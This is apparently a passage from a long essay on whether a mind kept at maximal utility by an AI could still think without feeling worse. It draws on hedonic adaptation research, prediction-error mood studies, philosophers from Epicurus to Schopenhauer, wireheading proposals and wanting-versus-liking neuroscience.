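Feelings about a bet fade within minutes. According to the theory of the hedonic treadmill, feelings about good and bad life events also fade, and people return to a fixed level of happiness. The most famous evidence for this comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked people to rate, from 0 to 5, how happy they were at that stage of their lives and how much they enjoyed everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a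 friend.

| Group | People | Present happiness | Everyday pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| People paralysed in accidents | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in everyday things. Brickman and his colleagues had predicted both results. They thought that breakfast would seem dull next to winning a fortune, and that the pleasures money can buy would wear off.

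The winners found small things like breakfast duller in comparison with the high point they had been through. This is about as close as ordinary life comes to premise 4. But a rating of 3.33 is still on the pleasant side of the scale, so everyday life had become less enjoyable for them without becoming unpleasant.

The paralysed group scored almost a full point below the comparison group, though still above the middle of the scale. These scores don't support the claim, often made by people citing the study, that paralysis hardly affects happiness. The samples were also small, and nobody had measured the winners' happiness before the win or the paralysed group's before the accident.

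In *Explaining Away*, Wilson and Gilbert propose that many feelings fade as people make sense of the events that caused them. People pay attention to events that concern them and that they don't yet understand, react emotionally, find an explanation, and then adapt. On this account, joy at a win fades as the win comes to seem ordinary. Some steady conditions may still go on feeling good or bad.

### Why feelings might have evolved to follow change

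In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled how natural selection might shape happiness. They assumed that happiness has a floor and a ceiling, and that people can't tell two very similar feelings apart. Suppose an animal has 20 distinguishable degrees of pleasure. If they cover every meal from nothing to 10,000 calories, each degree spans 500 calories, and a meal of 1,100 may feel the same as one of 1,400. If they cover only the 500 to 1,500 calories the animal can expect to find today, each degree spans 50 calories, and the difference between those two meals is obvious.

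The best design therefore keeps shifting the range to match the animal's prospects. When food becomes plentiful, the range moves up, and a meal that once felt like a feast now feels average. This explains why feelings respond so strongly to small departures from what a person expects, but, like Tomasik's headache scores, it doesn't settle where the zero point is.

Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents, which learned faster but were less happy, suggest a second advantage. The agents compared their results with a standard, which gave them a reason to keep exploring. Expectations helped most when rewards were rare or the environment kept changing, but agents did badly if the comparisons went unchecked or there were too many similar options. This discontent would be useless to Ruth at the peak, but her brain might produce it anyway, because it evolved in a world where there was usually something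 better to find.

In *Painful intelligence* (2024), Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, gives a bleaker account. He regards suffering as an error signal that the brain uses for learning. It comes mainly from frustration, which he defines as failing to get something the agent wanted or expected. Any agent with limited computing power, data and control over the world will make errors, and people can't switch the signal off. They also suffer when the brain replays past failures to learn more from them or imagines future ones while planning, because both produce the signal as though the failures were happening now.

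The phrase "wanted or expected" matters for Ruth because her expectations adjust to her thoughts, but her wants may not. If she still wants every moment to be worth 10, every thought frustrates her, however well she predicted it. Replay could then make her suffer for the same thought several times. So frustrated wants are a better basis for premise 4 than prediction errors.

However, Hyvärinen traces frustration to ignorance and weak control, and a superintelligent AI looking after Ruth could remove much of both. He also argues that people pursue their desires without limit and never feel they have achieved enough. If utility itself had no upper limit, there would be no peak state and premise 2 would be false. A brain of finite size presumably has a best state, but a mind that never feels it has enough might still be dissatisfied in that state.

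A system that works by detecting errors need not produce mostly bad feelings. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* (2022) also models well-being as the detection of errors between what a person predicts and what they experience. In its simulations, people who are well adapted to their surroundings encounter more things to approach than to avoid, because they can act to bring this about.

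### Conditions that do not fade

If feelings depended only on change, a steady misfortune would eventually stop hurting. The psychologist Richard Lucas tested this in 2007 with two large panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. In one, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Across the two surveys, life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Life satisfaction is not the same as valence, but the result is hard to reconcile with the theory that everyone returns to their original level of happiness. Psychologists have since revised that theory, and now think that people's usual levels are mostly above neutral, differ from person to person, and can change.

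Chronic pain is a more direct test because it is itself a feeling. Someone whose back has ached every day for ten years expects it to ache tomorrow, and it will still hurt even if it is no worse than expected. A defender of the change view might reply that the pain comes and goes, or that it keeps interfering with new plans. Both are often true, but neither explains why a constant ache is unpleasant on a day when the person had no plans.

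*3. Pain and pleasure* (2019), an essay on the Brains philosophy blog, proposes that pain represents a person's failure to escape a harm they are trying to avoid, and that pleasure represents success in getting a good they were after. Neither pain nor pleasure requires anything to change from one moment to the next. If this is right, Ruth can go on enjoying her state at 10 for as long as her mind represents it as a success, and a thought hurts only if it brings a harm that she is trying to avoid.

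Lasting differences between people are another problem for a pure change view. Daswani and Leike admit that their definition doesn't explain why people have different baseline levels of happiness, and suggest that the cause may be biological. In the gambling equation, the constant w₀ represents this baseline. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 2,043 participants. In four of the experiments, people gambled and rated their mood. Those with more depressive symptoms tended to have lower baselines, though the correlation was weak (−0.17). The distress that depression shares with anxiety was associated with a lower baseline, while symptoms specific to depression were associated with smaller mood reactions to prediction errors.

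If pleasantness depended only on change, someone who reacts weakly to errors should feel close to neutral most of the time. Depression usually feels much worse than neutral, and a low baseline would help to explain why. But the baseline supports the level view only indirectly. It shows that a person can feel good or bad when nothing is happening, but it doesn't show whether the feeling depends on how good their situation is.

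Calm contentment should in principle be good evidence for the level view, since a person can enjoy an afternoon in a garden without making progress towards anything. Carver and Scheier group contentment with relief, as feelings that come from doing well at avoiding threats. This account fits someone who has just paid off a debt better than someone resting in a garden. Good data are scarce, partly because researchers long neglected the quieter positive emotions, as the psychologist Maria McManus notes. They have begun to study them more.

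### Seven minutes of rest

*A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* (Jangraw, Keren and colleagues, 2023) reports the nearest thing to an experiment on an unchanging state. People were asked to stare at a cross on a screen and rate their mood every so often. In the first group of 40, mood fell by 22.4% of the scale in less than ten minutes. Among 886 people who started with a rest or a simple task, the average fall was 13.8% of the scale after 7.3 minutes. Most of the project's 28,482 participants were players of a phone game, and their mood fell much less.

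One group played a gambling game with random outcomes, in which prediction errors averaged zero. Their mood fell at about the same rate as that of people who were resting. If pleasantness were simply prediction error, their mood should have stayed near neutral. The simplest version of the view that pleasantness depends on how good things are doesn't predict a fall either, since nobody's situation was getting worse. The decline fits Carver and Scheier's theory better, because it predicts that people will feel bad when they expect to make progress and don't.

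The decline disappeared when people could do what they liked. Another 450 participants had seven minutes of free time, and their average mood was 65.7% of the scale before it and 66.6% after. In a comparison group that had to rest, mood dropped by about 8 points. The free group most often reported thinking, reading the news and standing up. These activities are not very exciting, and people staring at a cross can think too, which suggests that the lack of choice lowered the resting group's mood. Jangraw and colleagues also link the decline to constraint and to missing out on other activities.

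If that is the explanation, Ruth might suffer because the AI keeps pulling her back to one state, whether or not her thoughts hurt. But it is not certain what declines. In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* (2025), ratings of stress and excitement both fell as a task went on, in samples of 365 and 698 people. This looks more like people calming down than becoming unhappy.

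### How far a thought could lower Ruth's mood

Prediction errors explain much of why a person's mood rises and falls over a few minutes, but little of why some people are usually happier than others or why constant pain goes on hurting. No study has measured how much of valence as a whole depends on level and how much on change. The 47% from the gambling experiment isn't such a measurement, because it covers only the variation around each player's own constant.

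A rough model that combines the two would make Ruth's valence equal to a baseline, b, plus the sum of her recent prediction errors, with older errors fading as they did in the gambling experiments. In the worst case for her, she always expects to stay at 10, so each thought worth 9 produces an error of −1. If b is 3, one such thought lowers her valence to 2, which is still pleasant. If these thoughts continue without end, the errors add up to −1 − 0.61 − 0.37 − ... = −2.56, and her valence falls to 0.44, still slightly above zero.

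With a baseline of 2, a single thought would leave her at 1, which is still pleasant, but an endless series would take her to −0.56. The result also depends on how quickly she gets over things. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, within the range Rutledge and colleagues found, endless thoughts add up to −5, and even a baseline of 3 would not keep her above zero.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a weaker version: a drop in utility usually makes a person feel worse than they otherwise would, but it feels unpleasant only if recent disappointments outweigh their baseline. The four premises don't specify Ruth's baseline. If it is high, she can think without discomfort, and if it is below zero, she feels bad whether or not she thinks. Thinking makes a pleasant life unpleasant only if her baseline is positive but smaller than the drop in mood that her thoughts cause, which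 depends on how much utility she loses with each thought.

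## Whether a fully satisfied mind can still think and perceive

Under Premise 3, any thought or perception lowers Ruth's utility by some unspecified amount, which depends on the shape of her utility function near its peak. The premise would be false if the function were flat there.

If utility falls smoothly from its peak, small thoughts reduce it very little. A smooth curve is level at its highest point, so the loss near the top grows roughly with the square of the distance from the peak. If a thought that changes Ruth's state by one unit lowers utility by 1, a thought that changes her state by a tenth of a unit lowers utility by only 0.01.

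But an AI maximising utility might find a different kind of peak. Some maxima lie at a physical limit, such as the fastest rate at which a brain circuit can fire. The slope can be steep right up to such a limit, in which case moving a tenth as far from the maximum lowers utility by about a tenth as much. Nobody knows which shape a human utility function would have. Philosophers have long argued about the related question of what people would be like if they had everything they wanted.

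### Having nothing left to want

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that anyone could be fully satisfied. In *The Elements of Law* (1640) he reasoned that all delight is appetite and that appetite always aims at something further, so there can be "no contentment but in proceeding". Felicity, by which he meant continual delight, lies "not in having prospered, but in prospering". He gave the examples of Nero and Commodus, who had already reached the top when Nero took up music and poetry and Commodus took up fighting as a gladiator. People without such an ambition, he wrote, have to find diversion in games or business, and they complain of not knowing what to do "as of a great grief".

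This is nearly the change view, 350 years before Carver and Scheier. But it leads to a different conclusion about Ruth, because Hobbes would reject premise 2. He thought there was no highest state for the AI to put her in. In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners* in his later book *Leviathan*, he writes that a man whose desires are at an end can no more live than one whose senses and imagination have stopped. If the AI brought Ruth to that point, a new thought would do her good, since it might give her something to want. He also held that curiosity is a delight and that all novelty is therefore delightful, which contradicts premise 3.

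The *Leviathan* chapter gives a second reason for restlessness. People want to secure what they will desire in future as well as enjoy what they have now, and even kings keep seeking power because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without getting more. A superintelligent AI could deal with this by guaranteeing Ruth's future, but it could do nothing about the first reason if all delight really is appetite. That claim is doubtful, and Hobbes doesn't seem to hold to it consistently. He says that the sound of a bell or lute pleases by "continuance and equality", and a steady note isn't progress towards anything.

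Schopenhauer, in *The World as Will and Representation* (1819), is gloomier. He argues that even progress gives no real pleasure, because satisfaction only ends a want. A thirsty man drinks until his discomfort stops, then mistakes the neutral state that follows for a good one. When satisfaction comes too easily and leaves a person with nothing to desire, "a terrible void and ennui" follows, and existence becomes a burden. Schopenhauer therefore compares life to a pendulum swinging between pain and boredom.

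An AI that gave Ruth everything at once would be giving her this kind of easy satisfaction. Schopenhauer therefore reaches a conclusion as grim as that of the four premises, but without needing premise 3. Ruth suffers at the peak before any thought arrives, as she did in the LessWrong model with a negative constant. A thought might even bring relief. *Does Schopenhauer accept any positive pleasures?* (Fox, 2022) argues that Schopenhauer recognised pleasures of distraction as well as pleasures of satisfaction. On this reading, pain requires both an unsatisfied will and awareness of that dissatisfaction, so anything that draws a person's attention elsewhere, perhaps even the dog's bark, can ease it.

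This account of boredom has a problem. If all suffering comes from unmet wants, a bored person must want something, even if only something to want. Ruth would then not be fully satisfied, and she would rank a state with more for her to do above her current one. An AI that had found her peak would have found that state. The void seems to better describe people who get everything they listed and then discover that they had left something out.

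Plato, whom Schopenhauer cites as a predecessor, also thought that most pleasures are only relief, but he allowed exceptions, such as the smell of a rose, which we can enjoy without having missed it, and the contemplation of something we already know. Fox argues that Schopenhauer rejected both exceptions, partly because his ethics left no room for them. Schopenhauer held that compassion is the only moral motive, which requires that relieving pain be the only way to improve someone's life. His ethics therefore needed all pleasure to be relief, but that isn't evidence that it is.

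Plato's second exception matters most here. Suppose Ruth, at 10, goes over a proof she learned years ago and enjoys it, although she was missing nothing and gains nothing new. Premise 3 is then false for that thought, and a pure change view would also have trouble explaining her enjoyment.

### A flat top

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, described in *Principal Doctrines* the kind of utility function that would refute premise 3. He held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain has gone, and that once the pain of want ends, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. He and Schopenhauer could agree about what happens when a thirsty man drinks, but Epicurus thought the state that follows was the highest bodily pleasure, while Schopenhauer thought it was no pleasure at all.

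If Ruth's mind were built this way, a painless afternoon with friends and a painless afternoon of geometry would both score 10, and she could move between them without loss. The bark would lower her utility only if it hurt or frightened her. In a letter preserved in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (ed. R. D. Hicks, 1925), Epicurus says that a creature free from pain and fear has no need to look for anything it lacks.

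The same biography records a dispute that resembles the modern one between the two views of valence. The Cyrenaics, a rival school, recognised only pleasures of motion. Epicurus accepted those, giving joy and delight as examples, but added pleasures of rest, such as peace of mind. He comes close to the level view, with a ceiling on how good a person can feel. The Cyrenaics are closer to the change view, although a pleasure of motion need not be an improvement.

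Epicurus also thought that a pleasant life requires thinking. According to his letter, sober reasoning makes life pleasant because it gets rid of the beliefs that trouble people most. The *Principal Doctrines* add that the mind reaches the limit of its pleasure by reflecting on the things that alarm it. An AI might have a quicker way to remove Ruth's fear of death than letting her think it through, but on this theory her thinking would at least not get in the way of her happiness.

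Another Epicurean saying goes further, holding that in philosophy learning and enjoyment happen at the same moment. *Why knowing things is good* (2012), a post on the blog Kenodoxia, takes this to mean that knowledge is pleasant in itself. A person who learns that angry gods don't cause lightning will be less anxious in the next storm, but enjoys the understanding straight away. The post is more tentative about whether the pleasure continues after the learning ends. In a reply to a reader, the blogger suggests that learning something for the first time might fill a lack, but that recalling it is less plausibly described that way.

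If the pleasure of learning comes from that, a mind that lacks nothing might get no pleasure from new knowledge. But it would also lose nothing by learning, which is enough for premise 3.

However, few people's preferences look Epicurean. Most people who are in no pain would still rather talk to a friend than look at a wall. An AI that inferred their utility functions from such preferences would rank some painless states above others, whereas Epicurus held that all of them are equally pleasant. His account shows that a satisfied mind could think without losing any happiness, but it doesn't show that human minds are like that.

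### Thoughts that hurt

The ancient text that comes nearest to premises 3 and 4 is a Buddhist discourse, the Nibbāna Sutta. In the translation *Unbinding*, the monk Sāriputta tells his companions that unbinding, or nibbāna, is pleasant. One of them asks what pleasure there can be without any feeling. Sāriputta answers that the absence of feeling is itself the pleasure, and explains this through a series of nine meditative states, each quieter than the one before. The first four are

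- a state of rapture and pleasure, secluded from sensuality, in which deliberate thought continues;
- a state in which deliberate thought has stopped but rapture remains;
- a state in which rapture has faded and a calm bodily pleasure remains;
- a state of pure equanimity, with neither pleasure nor pain.

In each state, perceptions from an earlier stage are an affliction. Sensual perceptions trouble the meditator in the first state, perceptions to do with thought in the second, and perceptions of rapture in the third. In the fourth, according to the translator's note, even noticing one's equanimity disturbs the stillness. The pattern continues through four more states, including infinite space and nothingness. Sāriputta compares the affliction to pain in a healthy person. In a related discourse from dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha reports the same thing from his own practice.

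So rapture is a joy to someone rising into the second state but an affliction if it returns after they have reached the third, much as the change view would predict. The text also supports the idea that a very calm mind is easy to disturb. A milder everyday example is a dripping tap that people never notice in the daytime but may find maddening at night.

But in the first state Sāriputta describes, deliberate thought is part of the experience and disturbs nothing. It becomes an affliction only for a meditator who has gone beyond that state. The monks also reach these states by giving up desires, whereas the AI takes Ruth to her peak by satisfying hers. The discourse is religious teaching about trained meditators, so it is poor evidence about anyone whose state of mind came from an AI.

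In the ninth state, perception and feeling stop. Any perception would end this state, so premise 3 is true of it, but the person in it has no perceptions and therefore no unpleasant ones. If Ruth's thoughts hurt, an AI could likewise stop them and leave her feeling nothing. That would end her suffering, but anyone who wanted her to be happy could reasonably ask, as the monk did, where the pleasure was.

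### The dark room

One theory of the brain seems at first to make premise 3 true of everybody. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed that organisms act and perceive to keep surprise low. Surprise here means −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the brain's model gave to what it just observed. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits, and one that was certain has none.

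A mind whose utility is minus its surprise reaches its maximum utility, zero, only when it is certain of what comes next. Any perception that gives it new information must have had a probability below 1, so the perception carries some surprise and lowers utility. Premise 3 therefore holds for every informative perception, and only fully predicted perceptions are harmless. Such a mind should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals plainly don't behave this way, and critics of Friston's theory call this mismatch the dark room problem.

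Friston, the computer scientist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark replied in 2012 that what surprises a creature depends on what kind of creature it is. Evolution has given animals models of the world in which they are fed, warm and moving about, so an empty room surprises them. If an animal's model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a day without food, such a day carries about 10 bits of surprise. An hour of foraging, with its many small surprises, may produce less surprise in total than staying put. An animal that also expects to explore will be surprised if it never finds anything new.

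The reply works, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. A person locked in a dark room soon predicts the darkness almost perfectly and still gets hungry. An ordinary forecast would adjust to the lack of food, but the expectation of food has to stay fixed whatever happens, which makes it hard to tell apart from wanting food. A sceptic could say that the theory avoids the dark-room problem by including the animal's desires among its predictions.

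It hardly matters for Ruth whether exploration is something she expects or something she wants. Either way, a motionless and silent state cannot be her peak if her mind was built to look around. Jangraw's participants, whose mood fell while they stared at a cross, were in something like a dark room. But an AI that could rewrite Ruth's brain could replace its built-in expectation of food and novelty with an expectation of darkness, and the dark room would then be the best place for her. Premise 3 may therefore be false of Ruth now but become true once the AI has simplified her.

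### Better and worse, all above zero

If many states were equally and fully satisfying, a mind could think without becoming less satisfied, but it would have little reason to think about one thing rather than another. On Epicurus's plateau, Ruth might still rank one chess move above another, as a chess program does, but playing the better move would not improve her state. Useful thinking seems to require that some states matter more to the thinker than others.

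In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argues for using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering. People would instead live on "gradients of bliss". Every experience would feel good, but some would feel better than others, and these differences would guide behaviour as pleasure and pain do now. People would still take a hand off a hot stove, because leaving it there would feel less wonderful. Pearce contrasts his plan with experiments in which a rat presses a lever to stimulate its own brain for days, ignoring food and sleep and apparently never getting bored.

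To see what this would achieve, suppose that Anna's feelings range from −5 to 5 and Beth's from 5 to 15, and that they are otherwise alike. They have the same day:

| Moment | Anna | Beth | Change for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 0 | 10 | |
| Breakfast | 2 | 12 | +2 |
| A quarrel | −4 | 6 | −6 |
| A friend's letter | 3 | 13 | +7 |
| An evening walk | 1 | 11 | −2 |

Anna and Beth make the same choices because each step is better or worse by the same amount for both of them. On the level view, though, their lives are very different. Anna's average is 0.4 and Beth's is 10.4, and Beth feels better during the quarrel than Anna has ever felt. Beth can think about anything she likes, and even her worst thoughts are pleasant.

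On a pure change view, Anna and Beth have the same day. The quarrel is a fall of 6 for both and hurts them equally. If an engineer moved Anna up to Beth's range, she would enjoy a single gain of 10 and then feel as she always had. The numbers 5 and 15 would not describe anything Beth feels, because she would feel only the differences. Saying that Beth's whole range lies above zero already assumes that levels matter.

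Pearce's answer to premise 4 therefore depends on the level view being at least partly right. Persistent chronic pain and lasting differences in people's baselines are good reasons to think so. Pearce adds the case of tuberculosis patients who took the drug iproniazid in the early 1950s. Most had not been depressed, yet after a few weeks many felt exceptionally happy, and the effect did not wear off with continued use. He also points to people who are unusually cheerful by temperament but not manic. These examples are anecdotal, but they suggest that a person can have a higher level of mood and still lead a normal life.

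In the model that combines a baseline with prediction errors, Beth would avoid the fate that threatened Ruth. If Beth's baseline is 10, the endless disappointments that could lower Ruth's valence by 5 would still leave Beth's at 5.

The plan has a practical problem if happiness has a ceiling, as Rayo and Becker assumed. Suppose the ceiling is 10 and feelings must differ by at least half a unit to be distinguishable. Anna's range covers 20 steps, while Beth's, from 5 to 10, covers only 10. Beth would be happier than Anna but could distinguish fewer degrees of better and worse. Pearce describes an extreme case, euphoric mania, in which everything feels so right that the person finds it hard to believe anything could be wrong. To make as many distinctions as Anna, Beth would need a higher ceiling as well as a higher floor.

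### A peak that keeps moving

Andrés Gómez Emilsson's 2016 essay *Wireheading Done Right* focuses less on the upper limit of happiness than on the risk of getting stuck. Wireheading means altering one's own reward system to be happy all the time. Drugs work badly for this because their effects weaken with use and withdrawal brings on the opposite feeling. Brain electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but mice that can stimulate themselves neglect everything else. The essay notes that people with electrodes find it easier to resist pressing the button that stimulates them when they already feel good.

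Gómez Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, like the excitement of exercise; slow, like the feeling of a massage; and spiritual, which concerns the big picture. In his design, each kind gradually becomes less rewarding while it lasts and makes another kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, are energetic in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and blissfully relaxed at night. They always feel better than neutral but never feel compelled to stay in one state for long, and they keep learning.

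This reverses premise 3. Suppose that each kind of euphoria starts at 10 and fades to 7 as it continues, and that by then the next kind is worth 10. Leona's best state is then different from her current one, so switching improves her state. On the level view, she spends her whole life between 7 and 10. On the simplest change view, she loses 3 during each phase and regains it at each switch, so the changes add up to zero, though the switches themselves are pleasant.

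*Wireheading Done Right* offers some data on whether good moods can last. Hundreds of thousands of people recorded their moods on the social network Experience Project by choosing from 176 words. Those who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for unusually long periods. Many of them gave religious or spiritual reasons, but the essay says religion or spirituality probably wouldn't have this effect on everyone. The data fall far short of showing that bliss can be permanent, and the people who chose those words may already have been more cheerful than others.

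Both designs show how someone could always feel good and still think, if differences in how good she feels are enough to guide thought. But a strict maximiser would build neither. Beth averages 10.4 on a scale that goes up to 15, and Leona spends much of her time below 10. In his forum posts, collected as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce himself accepts that a superintelligence applying classical utilitarianism on a cosmic scale would not settle for gradients of good feeling. An AI maximising total happiness would hold Beth at 15 all day, leaving no differences in feeling to guide her thoughts.

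## Wanting, liking and the utility read from people's choices

In the example of Anna and Beth, differences in feeling guide what each woman does. If everyone worked that way, an AI could learn what makes people happy by watching what they choose. Premise 1, which holds that a mind ranks its possible states and moves towards the higher ones, makes this sound easier than it may be. The ranking that best explains a person's choices may be a poor guide to how they feel, and a person may not have a single ranking.

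### Two meanings of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives separate names to two quantities that economists have often confused. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which economists infer from the person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome feels.

Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

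People with normal memories can make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in the water for 90 seconds. The first 60 seconds were the same, but over the last 30 the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C, which still hurt, though usually less. When the participants had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus another 30 seconds. A second group of 37 people did much the same.

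Kahneman and his colleagues explain this by saying that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and almost ignore how long it lasted. Most participants (21 people) felt the pain ease as the water warmed. On a scale from 0 to 14, their average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain was at its worst at 60 seconds, the remembered pain would be 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. Seventeen of these 21 people chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who noticed little change.

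An AI that maximised decision utility would therefore give most of these people the longer trial. The experiments covered only short episodes that people sat through passively, and Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that experience is all that matters. An AI could also correct this particular mistake quite easily, because people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always pick the short one.

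Better information is less help when a person knows what an experience is like and is drawn to it anyway.

### Rats that enjoy sugar but never seek it

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge, now at the University of Michigan, tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. The experimenter puts the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to want it first.

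*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips normally when they tasted sugar. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their reactions weren't fixed. When experimenters raised dopamine in other rats, the animals pursued food more eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

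Berridge calls the drive to get a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". Wanting need not be a conscious wish, and it can even be for something harmful. In an experiment reported in the BBC's *The science of addiction*, rats got a mild shock if they touched a small metal stick that Berridge had fixed to a cage. Normal rats soon kept away, but rats whose dopamine system he had activated kept coming back to sniff and touch it.

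Human evidence helps because people can report what they enjoy, whereas lip-licking might be a reflex with no feeling behind it. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and some patients become apathetic about rewards, but they rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. In healthy people, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they want rewards, including drugs, without reducing how much they like them.

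Cocaine users have shown the reverse in the laboratory. They could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to feel or to affect the heart measurably, and they said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, while insisting they were trying both equally.

The dopamine system behind wanting is also larger and more robust than the system behind liking, which depends on a network of "hedonic hotspots", small patches of tissue that can intensify the pleasure of a taste. According to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, researchers have found these hotspots in parts of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the cortex. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that the network's fragility may be one reason people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

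Wanting and liking usually go together, which is why people confuse them. But *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a LessWrong post that applies this research to AI, cites an experiment in which wanting came before liking. Rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives immediately wanted very salty water, although they had only ever found it unpleasant.

Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory of addiction. Some researchers think instead that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, and others blame habit or weak self-control. If habit is the cause, choices are no better a guide to pleasure than they are on Berridge's theory. If withdrawal is the cause, choices are a better guide, because someone who takes a drug to stop feeling ill does feel better for taking it. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended.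 The evidence that dopamine is not needed for pleasure doesn't depend on who is right about addiction.

The distinction between wanting and liking also bears on premise 4. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine cells signal prediction errors, which the change view uses to explain how people feel. If dopamine mainly drives wanting, this signal could shape what people pursue without making the moment pleasant. Mood ratings from gambling experiments show that feelings follow prediction errors, but not that dopamine produces those feelings.

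### Two patients with electrodes

Rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains, like the one Pearce mentions, will endure foot shocks to reach the lever, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. This is direct evidence only of wanting, although it looks like overwhelming pleasure. A few human patients have been able to describe how such stimulation felt.

The best known is patient B-19, a 24-year-old man. In 1970 Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in B-19's brain as part of an attempt to make him heterosexual. American psychiatrists then still classified homosexuality as a disorder. B-19 had epilepsy and severe depression, and he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

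Heath let B-19 press buttons to stimulate his own brain, including the septal region, an area researchers had linked to pleasure. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures. B-19 stimulated this region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, or about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He protested whenever anyone took the device away.

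Accounts differ on what B-19 felt. Heath wrote that he reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria and relaxation. The BBC article, based on an interview with Berridge, concludes that B-19 probably took no pleasure in the stimulation and just felt compelled to press. It notes that he never called the experience wonderful.

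Neither account is very reliable. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into his data. B-19 also had good reason to tell his doctor what the doctor hoped to hear. On the other hand, a depressed man may enjoy something without calling it "fantastic". The case is therefore weak evidence for wanting without liking, although it is often presented as a dramatic example.

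*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. She usually kept the current at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. The stimulation was pleasurable but never led to orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

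At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She carried on despite disturbances of her heartbeat, and the finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She tampered with the device to make it stronger. At times she begged someone to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.

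This patient evidently both liked and wanted the stimulation, at least at first. Her wanting seems to have grown out of proportion to any pleasure. The report can't show whether her pleasure faded, because nobody measured it over the years. It also can't show how much of her anxiety came from the stimulation and how much from her pain and other problems.

Doctors publish cases like these because they are unusual. An electrode also affects many nerve fibres at once, so stimulating two patients through implants in different places hardly tests the same thing. The cases show that people can stimulate themselves compulsively even when it does them serious harm. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an earlier study of two of Heath's patients, found that people will stimulate themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. The controlled experiments with animals and drug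 users are much better evidence.

Mood and compulsion can also change over time. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who was euphoric in her first weeks of brain stimulation and fell in love with two neurologists. Later she developed a persistent shopping addiction. An AI that saw only her purchases would have concluded that she valued shopping very highly.

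### What an AI would learn from watching Ruth

Suppose an AI tries to work out Ruth's utility function from her behaviour. It assigns more utility to a state the more often she chooses it and the harder she works to reach it. Animal researchers know that this method has a weakness. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that any test that relies on what an animal chooses or how much it eats measures wanting as well as liking.

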